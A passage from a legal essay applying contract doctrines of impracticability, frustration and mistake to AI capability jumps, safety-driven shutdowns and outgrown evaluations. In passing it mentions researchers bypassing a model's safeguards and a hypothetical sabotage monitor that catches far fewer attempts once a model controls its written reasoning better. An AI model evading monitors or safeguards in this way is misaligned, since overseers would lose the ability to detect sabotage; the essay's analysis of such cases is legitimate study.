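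The UCC has a similar rule for sellers. New York's version, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, excuses a seller who complies in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. The official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version, add that the order must be beyond the risks the seller accepted. A seller who caused the order or colluded in obtaining it loses the excuse.

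An order that only makes performance more expensive is a much weaker excuse for not performing. In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist.* (1974), a dairy had promised milk to schools at a fixed price, and the New York Supreme Court treated hardship as insufficient to excuse performance, even when government action causes it. If a new law required every developer to pay for an outside audit, a developer with fixed-price customers would probably have to absorb the cost.

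Pandemic cases suggest that courts apply these rules strictly. The legal scholar Johnston, in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, found that courts almost never released commercial tenants from rent under the general doctrines when COVID-19 orders closed their businesses. He also searched for New York decisions citing *Kel Kim*, the state's leading case on impossibility since 1987. Of 195 decisions, only one granted an excuse. A court order in that case had forbidden the parties from having contact with each other, so the excused party could not perform without breaking the law, whereas the commercial tenants could still lawfully pay their rent. The count does not measure how often the defense succeeds, because a court may cite *Kel Kim* for other reasons and many disputes settle.

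New York's wording is also stricter than the Restatement's. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1988) applied section 261 and upheld a trial court's order on impracticability alone.

### What the promisor must still do

Under the Restatement, temporary impracticability generally suspends a duty without ending it. If only part of the performance has become impracticable, the promisor must still provide the rest, as long as the rest and any reasonable substitute for the missing part together amount to substantial performance.

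Under section 2-615(b), a seller who can supply only some of the goods it promised must divide the available supply fairly and reasonably among its customers. The seller may include regular customers who have no current contract, as well as its own needs for further manufacture, and must promptly tell each buyer how much to expect. If prices have risen since the contract, the official comments say that the seller should favour contract customers in cases of doubt and share supplies evenly among them, whatever price each one pays. Quimbee's *Cliffstar Corp. v. Riverbend Products, Inc.* describes a typical dispute. After a poor tomato harvest, Riverbend cut its deliveries of tomato paste and allocated them by each customer's needs and sales history. Cliffstar received less than a million pounds and sued.

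A capability jump could create a similar shortage of computing power. If new monitoring uses a sixth of a developer's chips, the developer can serve fewer customers. It might also want to reserve some of the remaining chips to train its next model. It is unclear whether training would count as "further manufacture", and customers would have good reason to object that the developer was cutting their service to support future sales.

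It is also unclear whether section 2-615 applies to AI access. The section is in Article 2 of the UCC, which governs goods, meaning movable things. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but a customer who uses a model over the internet receives no copy of it, so the contract looks more like one for services. The parallel rule for leases of goods, set out on a New York State Senate page, raises the same difficulty.

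Judges sometimes use the UCC as a guide in cases it doesn't govern. Judge Wright cited its comments in a shipping case, but Judge Mulligan refused to apply one of them because carrying oil is not a sale of goods. The Restatement is therefore the safer starting point for most AI contracts. The general excuse would be much the same under either text, but a customer would find it harder to invoke the UCC's detailed rules for dividing a short supply.

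### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering both. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required it to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

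The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for every customer, leaving its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) gives the same dates.

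The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the government was mistaken about what the bypass added, but the mistake would have little effect on the impracticability excuse. Anthropic thought the order unwise and criticised the process behind it, but accepted it as legal and complied, which is consistent with good faith.

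Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so a court would first ask whether a customer's contract promised that model. If the contract promised it for a year and had no clause about government orders, Anthropic would have a strong excuse for not supplying a foreign customer during the weeks when supply was illegal, unless the customer could show that Anthropic had caused the order or accepted the risk of it.

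US citizens could lawfully have used Fable 5 throughout, so Anthropic would have to argue that obeying the order made it impracticable to serve them too. The wording of section 264 and section 2-615 allows this argument, because under both, compliance with an order can make performance impracticable even if the order did not forbid that particular performance. The argument was strong on the evening of 12 June because Anthropic could not tell its users apart, and even an American company's account might be used by foreign employees. Serving everyone would almost certainly have broken the order.

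The argument weakens with time. Over 18 days, a business customer could have proved its users' citizenship and restricted its account to those users. Selective access was workable by 26 June, when the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. However, that access needed government approval and went to a small group that was easier to check than the public. A court would probably excuse the first days for everyone. For the last week or so, Anthropic would have to explain why it could not serve American businesses that could prove who their users were. Checking millions of individual subscribers would have been much harder to justify for so short an outage.

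Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the episode, advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Another developer that ignored this advice and then shut out its American customers under a similar order would find it harder to call the shutdown unavoidable.

The excuse based on the export controls ended when the controls did. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic could argue that tighter filtering was a condition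 of restoring access. But a customer whose contract promised the original level of service could dispute this, because Anthropic negotiated its commitments rather than obeying an order. The section on what follows a successful plea covers whether customers could recover money for the lost weeks.

### A safeguard that becomes three times as expensive

A duty to protect is harder to escape. Suppose a developer promises a bank, at a fixed price for three years, that its safeguards will block 99% of a defined class of attacks on the bank's AI service. In the second year, another company releases a much stronger model, attackers start using it, and keeping the safeguards at 99% costs the developer three times as much.

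Tripling is more than any of the increases that courts in the shipping cases found too small to excuse performance, so the developer has some argument for being excused. But a court would have to decide whether to measure the increase in the cost of protection alone or in the cost of the whole service. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra added about 20% to the computing it covered. If the bank's service has similar costs, 100 units of ordinary computing need 20 units of protection. Tripling the protection raises the total from 120 units to 160, an increase of one third, which is close to the increase that American Trading had to absorb.

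The developer also faces an unfavorable precedent about new technology. In 1956 the Federal Reserve Board ordered a computer for $231,800 from Wegematic, which had advertised it as revolutionary. Wegematic then reported engineering problems that would take one to two years and $1 million to $1.5 million to fix, with success likely but not certain. Judge Friendly (1966), in *United States of America v. Wegematic Corporation*, refused to excuse the company. He saw no reason to think that "the risk of the revolution's occurrence falls on the purchaser". Otherwise a manufacturer could win business with ambitious promises and abandon the contract whenever the technology fell short.

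The redesign would have cost more than four times the price of the order, but Friendly compared that cost with the whole computer programme. Selling even 25 machines at the price of the comparable IBM model would have brought in about $10 million. A developer that builds one set of safeguards for thousands of customers would face the same comparison, and the bank's share of the extra cost might be small.

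The developer could argue that Wegematic misjudged its own machine, whereas nobody could have known how strong another company's model would be. That distinction is fair, but it does not establish impracticability. The bank paid for a stated level of protection over three years because attacks might get worse, so a court could easily conclude that the developer had accepted that risk.

The developer may also have other ways to perform, as the ships had another route to Asia. It could restrict the features that attackers exploit or move the bank to a system that is easier to defend, if the contract allows it. Under the D.C. Council's published comments, increased cost excuses a seller only if an unforeseen event "alters the essential nature of the performance". Tripling the spending on the same kind of filtering does not change the kind of performance.

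A developer could have an excuse if a new privacy law forbade the monitoring its safeguards depend on, or if the total cost of the service rose tenfold with no alternative available. A developer that promised to stop every jailbreak would not be excused when it failed, because it would have had reason to know of the obstacle when it signed. Anthropic has said publicly that perfect resistance does not appear possible today.

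The developer has to decide whether to keep protecting the bank while the dispute continues. If it stops and later loses, it owes damages for the breach. If it continues and sues for the extra cost, its performance becomes evidence that the commitment was practicable. Wirtz suspects that this hurt the Suez shipowners, who spared their customers a larger loss by completing their voyages and then had to persuade a judge that completing them had been impossible.

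## Frustration and mistake: when performance loses its point

Impracticability protects a party whose own performance has become too hard or illegal. It is little help to a customer whose only duty is to pay, because a capability jump doesn't make paying harder. If the jump has made the service useless, the customer has to plead frustration of purpose, which excuses a party when performance is still possible but an event has destroyed the purpose both parties understood the contract to serve. If the service was already useless at signing and neither party knew it, the customer has to plead mistake instead.

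### The coronation cases

In June 1902 Henry hired Krell's flat on Pall Mall, in London, for the two days of King Edward VII's coronation processions. A notice in the window had advertised the view. The price was £75, and Henry paid £25 in advance. The letters confirming the deal did not mention the coronation. The king then fell ill, the processions did not take place, and Henry refused to pay the other £50.

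In *Krell v Henry* (1903), the Court of Appeal held that Henry did not have to pay. He could still have used the flat for two days, but the court regarded the view of the processions as the foundation of the contract for both sides. It contrasted Henry with a man who hires a cab, at an inflated £10, to see the Derby at Epsom. If the race is cancelled, the man still owes the fare, because the cabman agreed to drive him to Epsom regardless of why he wanted to go.

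The same three judges decided *Herne Bay Steam Boat v Hutton* (1903) the other way. Hutton had hired a steamboat to take passengers to see the king's review of the fleet at Spithead and cruise round the ships. The review did not take place, but Hutton still had to pay. The fleet remained at anchor, so the cruise was still possible, and the court treated the review as Hutton's own reason for hiring the boat.

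These results are hard to reconcile if the test is whether the other side knew the purpose, because Hutton's written contract mentioned the review and Henry's letters did not mention the coronation. Weiskopf (1996) suggests in *Frustration of Contractual Purpose* that Krell had in effect agreed to supply a view of a procession and could not do so, so his case resembles that of the burnt music hall in *Taylor v Caldwell*. The steamboat company had agreed to supply a boat, and it still could. If Weiskopf is right, a buyer's disappointed purpose counts only if it was part of what the seller agreed to provide. The description of the service in an AI contract would then matter more than anything the customer said about its plans.

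### How much purpose has to be lost

Section 265 of the Restatement states the American rule that a party's remaining duties end if a later event substantially frustrates that party's principal purpose. The requirements about basic assumptions, fault and the allocation of risk are the same as for impracticability. The official comment, which Weiskopf quotes, describes performance that has become "virtually worthless" to the party receiving it. A deal that has merely become unprofitable does not qualify.

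American courts recognise this rule far more often than they apply it. Weiskopf cites a 1953 survey that found no American court of last resort had expressly relied on the doctrine, and a 1960 study that found only 29 published decisions granting relief. The pandemic brought many new claims, and Schwartz (2022), in *Frustration, the MAC Clause, and COVID-19*, reports that courts rejected almost all of them. The exception was a Massachusetts decision that excused the café chain Caffé Nero from paying rent while a state order barred indoor service. The lease allowed the company to use the premises only as a café, so it could not use them for anything else.

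English courts ask whether events have made performance radically different from what the parties agreed. The test comes from *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956). A builder had agreed to build 78 houses for a local council in eight months, for about £92,000. Labour was scarce and the work took 22 months. The builder argued that frustration had ended the contract, which would have let it claim more than the agreed price. The House of Lords rejected this argument. Lord Radcliffe explained that hardship and expense are not enough, and that the party must be able to say, "It was not this that I promised to do." The builder could not say this because it had built the houses it promised.

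### A headquarters in the wrong country

The High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019) shows how little a modern English court may accept as a common purpose. The European Medicines Agency, an EU body, had its headquarters in London. According to the law firm Ashfords' *Frustration*, the building was newly built to the agency's specification. The agency signed an agreement for lease in 2011 and took the lease in 2014, for 25 years with no break clause. Bird & Bird's *Canary Wharf (BP4) T1 Ltd v European Medicines Agency* puts the lease's value at £500 million.

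In 2017 the agency told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. It argued that an EU agency could not lawfully keep its headquarters outside the EU, and that it would be paying "double rent", for an office in Amsterdam and for one in London that it could not use.

Mr Justice Marcus Smith rejected both the illegality argument and the common-purpose argument, as Wicks and Chew, two of the landlord's barristers, reported. He accepted that the parties could not reasonably have foreseen Brexit in 2011, but he found no shared purpose beyond the terms of the lease. The agency had wanted a purpose-built office on flexible terms at a low rent, while the landlord had wanted a long and reliable income. Kovac and Aubrecht (2022), in *Frustration of Purpose, Brexit, the COVID-19 Pandemic and Commercial Contracts*, quote his finding that the lease expressly provided for the agency's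 involuntary departure. The agency could transfer the lease to someone else, whatever its reason for leaving.

Wallace's *Brexit* (2019) reported that the agency had permission to appeal on all grounds. The parties settled before the hearing, and the agency sublet the space to the office company WeWork. The premises no longer served the agency's purpose but still had value to another occupier.

### A test that every new model passes

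Suppose a developer pays an outside laboratory $1 million a year for three years to run a set of hacking tests on each new model. The developer wants to know when a model crosses a capability threshold. In the second year, a new model solves every test. The laboratory can keep running the tests, but stronger models will also get full marks, so the results will not show how far past the threshold those models are. OpenAI retired two of its own automated tests for much the same reason.

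The developer has a better argument about common purpose than the medicines agency had, because people buy hacking tests to learn about hacking ability, and the laboratory knew that. But the developer would find it harder to show that the purpose has been almost wholly lost. A perfect score still proves that the model can do everything in the tests, which may be all the developer needs if it set its threshold at that level. The tests would also remain informative about smaller and cheaper models. And because AI models so often outgrow their tests, a court might doubt that either party assumed this model would not.

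The wording of the contract could settle the matter. If the laboratory agreed to run a named list of tests, it is in the cabman's position and can collect its fee. If it agreed to determine whether each model has crossed the threshold, it must find harder tests or be in breach, and either way the developer doesn't need an excuse. Frustration would be most plausible if the contract was to assess one named model against the threshold using only the listed tests, and those tests turned out to be uninformative about that model.

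The developer could not use the same event to escape a promise to its own customers that it would run the tests before each release. Frustration of purpose protects the party whose purpose has failed. The customers wanted assurance, which the tests no longer give them much of, while the developer can still run the tests at the same cost. Any plea of frustration would therefore belong to the customers, who might want to stop paying.

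### A monitor that the model outgrows

A bank licenses a monitoring tool for three years. The tool reads the written reasoning of the model that runs the bank's customer service and flags signs of sabotage. When the bank signs, the tool catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts. A year later the bank moves to a new model that, like Astra, has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor had, and the tool now catches only 40%.

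The bank's security staff might reasonably consider the tool inadequate, but in law a monitor that catches two attacks in five is far from worthless, and the bank would probably have to keep paying. Buyers of companies often negotiate a lower threshold for withdrawing from a deal. Schwartz describes one example, the material adverse change clause (covered in a later section), which lets a buyer withdraw if the target company's business has deteriorated "materially".

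If the success rate fell to 2%, the loss would be severe enough, and the dispute would then be about what the vendor had agreed to supply. A licence to use the tool with any model the bank chooses resembles the agency's lease. The vendor has supplied something flexible, and the bank has taken the risk that its next model will be a poor match. A licence restricted to one named model is closer to Caffé Nero's lease, but the bank would have to show that it had lost the use of that model, for example because the developer had withdrawn it. If the old model is still available, the bank can go back to it and the monitor will work as well as before.

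If the vendor had guaranteed a 90% success rate, the bank could sue for breach, and the vendor would be the one needing an excuse.

### Computing power during a training delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. No particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei wrote that developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", though he still considered halting AI development completely to be infeasible and undesirable.

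Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that this was the same delay, and that outsiders can't check the original date or the new one. That would matter in court because a party pleading frustration has to prove what it lost.

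Anthropic owes its computing suppliers large sums whether or not it is training a new model. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) put its total computing and infrastructure commitments at about $895.4 billion, half of it due before December 2030. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The Amazon agreement requires Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must make up any shortfall in cash and can leave only if Amazon commits a material breach. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported similar shortfall terms at Google.

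The Amazon minimum, spread evenly over ten years, comes to about $1.3 billion for six weeks. Suppose Anthropic asked a court to excuse it from paying that amount because the delay had left it with nothing to train. The shortfall term alone would probably defeat the claim, because it requires payment however little Anthropic uses. Kovac and Aubrecht argue that courts should enforce the parties' express assignment of a risk. Like the landlord at Canary Wharf, Amazon also has an interest in a long and predictable income. The six-week delay is little more than 1% of the term. Anthropic also chose to delay, which the next section treats as a separate obstacle.

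The chips probably wouldn't sit idle, either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, so a training delay could free a lot of capacity. But Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. It could use the freed chips to serve customers or to replace some of those expensive purchases. Some hardware may suit training better than serving, but a partial loss of value isn't frustration. In *Lloyd v Murphy* (1944), which Weiskopf cites, the California Supreme Court held a tenant to a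 lease because government regulations had restricted the tenant's use of the premises but not ended it.

Anthropic could more easily end its agreements with one supplier, Elon Musk's xAI. CNA reported that the September draft of the prospectus described them as largely cancelable on 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes a fee of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. But a six-week delay would end before the notice period did, so the right to cancel would protect Anthropic only against a longer pause.

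A smaller developer could have a stronger claim. Suppose it rents a cluster of chips for eight weeks, at a premium price, to train one named model, and the contract forbids any other use. A week before the rental starts, a regulator suspends all training of such models for three months. The owner can still provide the chips and the developer can still pay, but the developer can't lawfully use them for the purpose both sides had in mind. This is close to *Krell* and to the Caffé Nero case. If the contract had let the developer run other jobs or resell the time, the developer would probably have to pay.

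### An ability that nobody had found

Another coronation case shows that the legal result can depend on when the contract was made. At 11 a.m. on 24 June 1902, Griffith agreed to pay Brymer £100 for a room overlooking the procession. About an hour earlier, the king's doctors had decided to operate, so the procession could not go ahead, but neither party knew. In *Griffith v Brymer* (1903), the judge held that the contract was void for mistake, and Griffith got his £100 back. Henry had made his contract four days earlier, before the doctors' decision, so it was valid until the cancellation frustrated it.

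The same distinction applies to AI models. If a model gains an ability through further training or a new version after the parties sign, a later event has upset their assumption. If the model already had the ability when they signed but nobody had found it, the parties were mistaken about an existing fact.

Under section 152 of the Restatement, a party can cancel a contract if both sides were mistaken about a basic assumption when they made the contract, and the mistake has a material effect on the agreed exchange. A wrong prediction does not count as such a mistake, so the rule can cover a false belief that a particular model cannot write a working attack, but not a false prediction that no model will be able to before 2028.

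Section 154 then determines whether the party seeking to cancel bears the risk of the mistake. It does if the contract says so, or if it knew that its knowledge was limited but treated that knowledge as sufficient, which lawyers call conscious ignorance. A court may also place the risk on a party because that is reasonable in the circumstances.

In the best-known American case, *Sherwood v Walker* (1887), a Michigan breeder sold a cow, Rose 2d of Aberlone, for about $80, her approximate value as beef, because he believed she was barren. Before delivery he discovered that she was pregnant and worth at least $750, and he refused to hand her over. The Michigan Supreme Court held that he could cancel the sale if both sides had believed she was barren, because a barren cow was a substantially different animal from a breeding one. The dissenting judge thought that the buyer had hoped she might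 breed, so there was no shared mistake and the seller had made a bad bargain.

A developer could be in the breeder's position. Suppose it sells a copy of a small model's weights for $200,000 as a customer-service tool, and before delivery its testers find that the model is excellent at discovering software flaws and worth a hundred times as much. *Sherwood* would support a refusal to deliver. The main obstacle is conscious ignorance. Developers know that tests can miss abilities, so one that sells a model after a few quick checks has arguably accepted the risk. The contract may also assign the risk. In *Lenawee County v Messerly* (1982), the Michigan Supreme Court refused to undo the sale of a rental property with an unusable sewage system, because the buyers had agreed to accept it in its present condition. Software is often sold on similar "as is" terms. These usually place the risk of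 defects on the buyer, but it is less clear that they would place the risk of an unexpectedly valuable ability on the seller.

English law is stricter. In *Great Peace Shipping v Tsavliris* (2002), a salvage company hired a ship for at least five days to stand by a damaged vessel and, if necessary, rescue its crew. Both sides believed the ships were about 35 miles apart, but they were about 410 miles apart. The salvage company cancelled only after finding a closer ship, and refused to pay. The Court of Appeal ordered it to pay the five-day minimum, because a shared mistake voids a contract only if it makes the agreed performance impossible or essentially different, and the hired ship could still have arrived in time to do several days of useful work. By the same reasoning, if a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a model but can add safeguards within a week and continue the service,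 an English court would probably hold both sides to the contract.

Mistake is also an awkward way to escape a duty to protect. Cancelling a contract for mistake normally undoes all of it, so a developer that proved the mistake could not drop the expensive safeguards and keep collecting the customer's fees.

### How testing can change the doctrine

In March a developer agrees to supply a bank with a model that both believe cannot write working attacks. The developer updates the model in June. In September an outside researcher shows that the model can write such attacks, and the restrictions that follow make the service much less useful to the bank. At first the June update seems to have given the model this ability, and the bank pleads frustration. Then testers run the September test on a stored copy of the March version, which also writes working attacks. The dispute is now about mistake,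 because the shared belief was already false when the parties made the agreement.

Under American law, the change could help the bank. It would have to show only that the mistake had a material effect on the exchange, rather than that its purpose was almost wholly lost. The developer would have reason to argue that the ability arrived in June, or that the bank had known how little testing anyone had done. If the developer has deleted the March version, both sides will have to argue from indirect evidence.

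Even a successful retest may not settle the date. Suppose the March model could write attacks only with the help of agent software that another company released in July. Its weights have not changed since the parties signed, but nobody could have made it write those attacks in March, so a court could reasonably treat the July release as a new event. If the researcher needed only a better-worded request, the model already had the ability in March. The bypass that Amazon researchers found in Claude Fable 5 within days of its release seems to be the second kind of case, although the government order that followed was clearly a later event.

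Both pleas can also fail when tests reveal a capability after the contract is signed. Suppose a customer had signed up for Astra on 20 August 2026, after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating and before it confirmed one. If Astra already had the ability that day, the confirmation only revealed an existing fact, so frustration would not apply. OpenAI could hardly plead mistake, since it had publicly said that it did not know. The customer would also struggle to plead mistake, because it could have read the announcement.

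This gives developers an uncomfortable incentive to keep test reports vague, because a report that lists what the tests might have missed is good evidence of conscious ignorance. But keeping quiet is also legally risky. If the developer knew about the ability and the customer did not, the mistake was not shared, and the customer may be able to cancel the contract for misrepresentation or, in some circumstances, for failure to disclose.

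## Two limits on excuse: foreseeable events and events of one's own making

A party that proves an event made its performance impracticable, or left the contract pointless, can still lose if the event was foreseeable when the contract was signed or if the party brought it about. Both limits are awkward for AI developers, because they publish descriptions of the dangerous abilities they expect and then train the models that turn out to have them.

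### Why foresight counts against an excuse

A party that foresees a risk can charge more, buy insurance or ask for a clause. If it signs without doing any of these, a court can reasonably infer that it accepted the risk. Some judges have gone further and treated foreseeability as a complete bar to excuse. But an imaginative lawyer can foresee almost anything, including the fires and wars behind the classic cases, so a complete bar would leave little of the doctrine.

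The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected foreseeability as a bar to excuse in *The Opera Company of Boston, Inc. v. the Wolf Trap Foundation* (1987). The opera company had agreed to give four performances at Wolf Trap, a theatre in a national park in Virginia, for $272,000. On the last evening, a thunderstorm cut off the electricity. About 3,000 people had already arrived and 3,500 more were on their way, and the Park Service did not want them on unlit paths through the woods. Wolf Trap cancelled the performance and withheld the final payment. The trial judge had held that Wolf Trap had no excuse, because the park had lost power before and another outage was foreseeable.

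The appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. It called foreseeability "at best but one fact" and told the trial judge to decide whether a power cut had been likely enough that Wolf Trap should have guarded against it or bargained for protection. Judge McMillan dissented, pointing out that a Wolf Trap official had recommended emergency power the summer before and that a one-sentence clause about power failures would have taken a few seconds to write. The majority's test is more realistic, since nobody negotiates over every improbable event, but McMillan's facts would count heavily against Wolf Trap even under that test.

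English law also leaves room for an excuse when the parties foresaw the event. In *The Eugenia* (1964), both parties to a 1956 ship charter had known that the Suez Canal might close, and had tried and failed to agree on a clause about it. The charterers sent the ship into the canal, and the closure trapped it there until January 1957. They argued that the closure would have frustrated the contract even if the ship had stayed outside, because it would have had to go round Africa. Lord Denning disagreed, because the longer route would have taken 138 days instead of 108 and would not have harmed the cargo. But he accepted that a closure could frustrate a contract in a proper case even though the parties had foreseen it, because they had not provided for it.

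The failed negotiation proved that both sides saw the risk, but not which of them had agreed to bear it. The same would be true if a developer and a customer discussed a clause on capability jumps and then dropped it to get the deal signed.

### Kind, timing and size

How foreseeable an event was depends partly on how broadly the court describes it. In the Court of Appeal's *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ* (2007), usually called *The Sea Angel*, a salvage company had hired a small tanker for up to 20 days, at $13,000 a day, to take oil off a wreck near Karachi. Afterwards, the port refused to let the tanker leave because it wanted security for pollution claims against the wreck's owners. The company returned the tanker about 108 days late and, if the contract still stood, owed roughly $1.4 million in extra hire.

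The company's solicitor had 30 years' experience of salvage and had never known a port to hold salvors over someone else's pollution. The court described the risk more broadly, as the unreasonable detention of a salvage ship by local authorities. Salvors knew about that risk, and the industry's standard terms covered it. This was one reason the court refused to find frustration. Its other reasons included that the charter placed the risk of delay on the salvage company and that experts expected a Pakistani court to rule within four to six weeks.

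Lord Justice Rix, who gave the main judgment, treated foreseeability as a matter of degree. The less foreseeable an event's type and impact, the more the event helps the party seeking an excuse. He cited an earlier case in which a very long strike had frustrated a charter that expressly provided for strikes, because the strike went beyond the risk the parties had allocated.

The parties may have foreseen the kind of capability jump, its timing and its size to different degrees. Suppose a developer signs a two-year contract and a new model then learns to write working attacks. Both sides probably knew that some model would do this eventually, but they may not have expected it within two years, or expected the model to defeat every safeguard on the market. A customer opposing the developer's claim to be excused would argue that AI models improved, as everyone knew they would. Judging by *The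 Sea Angel*, an English court might well accept that broad description of the kind of event, but it would still have to consider timing and size.

### How predictable jumps have been

A jump in AI capability is a kind of event that is easy to foresee. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

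The timing of a jump is harder to foresee. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. These figures measure distance from a fitted line, so they are only a rough guide to how far off an advance forecast would be, and a forecast three years ahead would normally be less accurate. An error of seven months would matter much more in a one-year contract than in a ten-year lease.

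The index mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, partly because spending on the search rose at the same time. Epoch AI also explains why some observers saw no jump. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good, and many older tests were too easy to separate the two models. A party that relied on those tests might in good faith have missed a jump that was obvious on newer ones.

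In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview did not break the trend given its size and the time that had passed, though he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. If he is right, the jump was more foreseeable to Anthropic, which knew the model's size, than to a customer that did not.

Scores on a single test can move much faster than a broad index. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans could solve every environment in the test, while the leading models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 99% for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% on the standard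 setup. If a contract imposed new duties once a model scored 80%, whether GPT-6.2 Astra had triggered them would depend on the setup.

On this evidence, a party that signed in early 2026 could fairly say that the speed of these gains surprised it. That argument gets weaker for contracts signed after each new jump, because courts judge foreseeability at the date of the contract. The solicitor in *The Sea Angel* had never seen a case of detention by a port before, but he accepted that anyone drafting a contract now had to take that risk into account. A developer that signs a contract in December 2026 will struggle to persuade a court that it expected models to improve smoothly.

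### A threshold three years away

Suppose a developer agrees to supply a hospital group with a model for 24 months at a fixed price that includes whatever safeguards the model needs. Both sides expect the model to cross a cybersecurity threshold in 36 months. Assume that errors in such forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 9 months, so about two thirds of thresholds are crossed within 9 months of the forecast date.

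The crossing falls within the contract only if it comes at least 12 months early. That is 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33 standard deviations below the mean, so under a normal distribution the probability is about 9%.

Whether a 9% risk counts as foreseeable depends on the wording of the test. The Court of Appeal quoted two versions from a legal textbook. Under the first, foresight implies acceptance of the risk only if any person of ordinary intelligence would have regarded the event as likely, and a 9% chance does not meet that standard. Under the second, the parties need only have been able to foresee the event "as a real possibility", and 9% is probably enough. The test in the opera case is whether the risk was worth guarding against. If an early crossing would cost the developer $5 million, the expected cost is about $450,000, enough to justify a clause or a higher price.

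The result depends on the size of the forecast error. With a standard deviation of 6 months the probability falls to about 2%, and with 12 months it rises to about 16%. The date of the crossing also matters. Under the original assumptions, the chance of a crossing in the first year is only about 0.4%, so a developer that faces one in month 10 has a much better claim to surprise than one that faces it in month 23. If the parties extend the contract to 36 months without updating the forecast, the chance of a crossing during the contract rises to 50%, and the developer has almost no claim to surprise.

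An advance seven months ahead of trend, like that of Mythos Preview, would bring the crossing forward to month 29, after the contract had ended. An advance 13 months ahead, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would bring it forward to month 23. The normal distribution may understate the chance of very early crossings if progress comes in bursts.

The developer may also know more than the hospital group. If its internal forecast put the crossing at 18 months, with the same error, the chance of a crossing during the contract would be about 75%. If that forecast came out in court, the developer could hardly claim to be surprised, but the hospital group still could, because it had seen only the public estimate.

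### Does naming a threshold prove foresight?

OpenAI defined a Critical model in its framework 16 months before it announced in August 2026 that Astra might be one. Axios quoted OpenAI's comment that "we always said we would take action", which makes the August pause sound planned. If OpenAI ever argued in court that Astra was unforeseen, the other side would cite the framework and that comment as evidence against it.

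OpenAI's safety framework would be good evidence that the company foresaw this kind of event. It would be much weaker evidence that OpenAI foresaw the timing, because it gave no date for the first Critical model. It might also be weak evidence that OpenAI foresaw the size of the event, if a model went far beyond the threshold and no known safeguard worked on it. In *The Sea Angel*, the salvage industry's standard terms also named the risk that materialised, and the Court of Appeal treated those terms as highly relevant but not decisive. A safety framework should be treated similarly.

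The framework is public, so a customer that signed after April 2025 could have read the definition of Critical and would also have trouble claiming that it never imagined such a model.

If a contract incorporates the framework, the parties have already provided for the event, and a court would normally apply their terms. It would excuse a party only if events went well beyond those terms. For example, the contract might let the developer suspend service for 60 days after a Critical rating while it builds new safeguards. If nobody has found adequate safeguards two years later, the developer could compare itself to the ship charterers whose strike clause did not cover a strike as long as the one that occurred.

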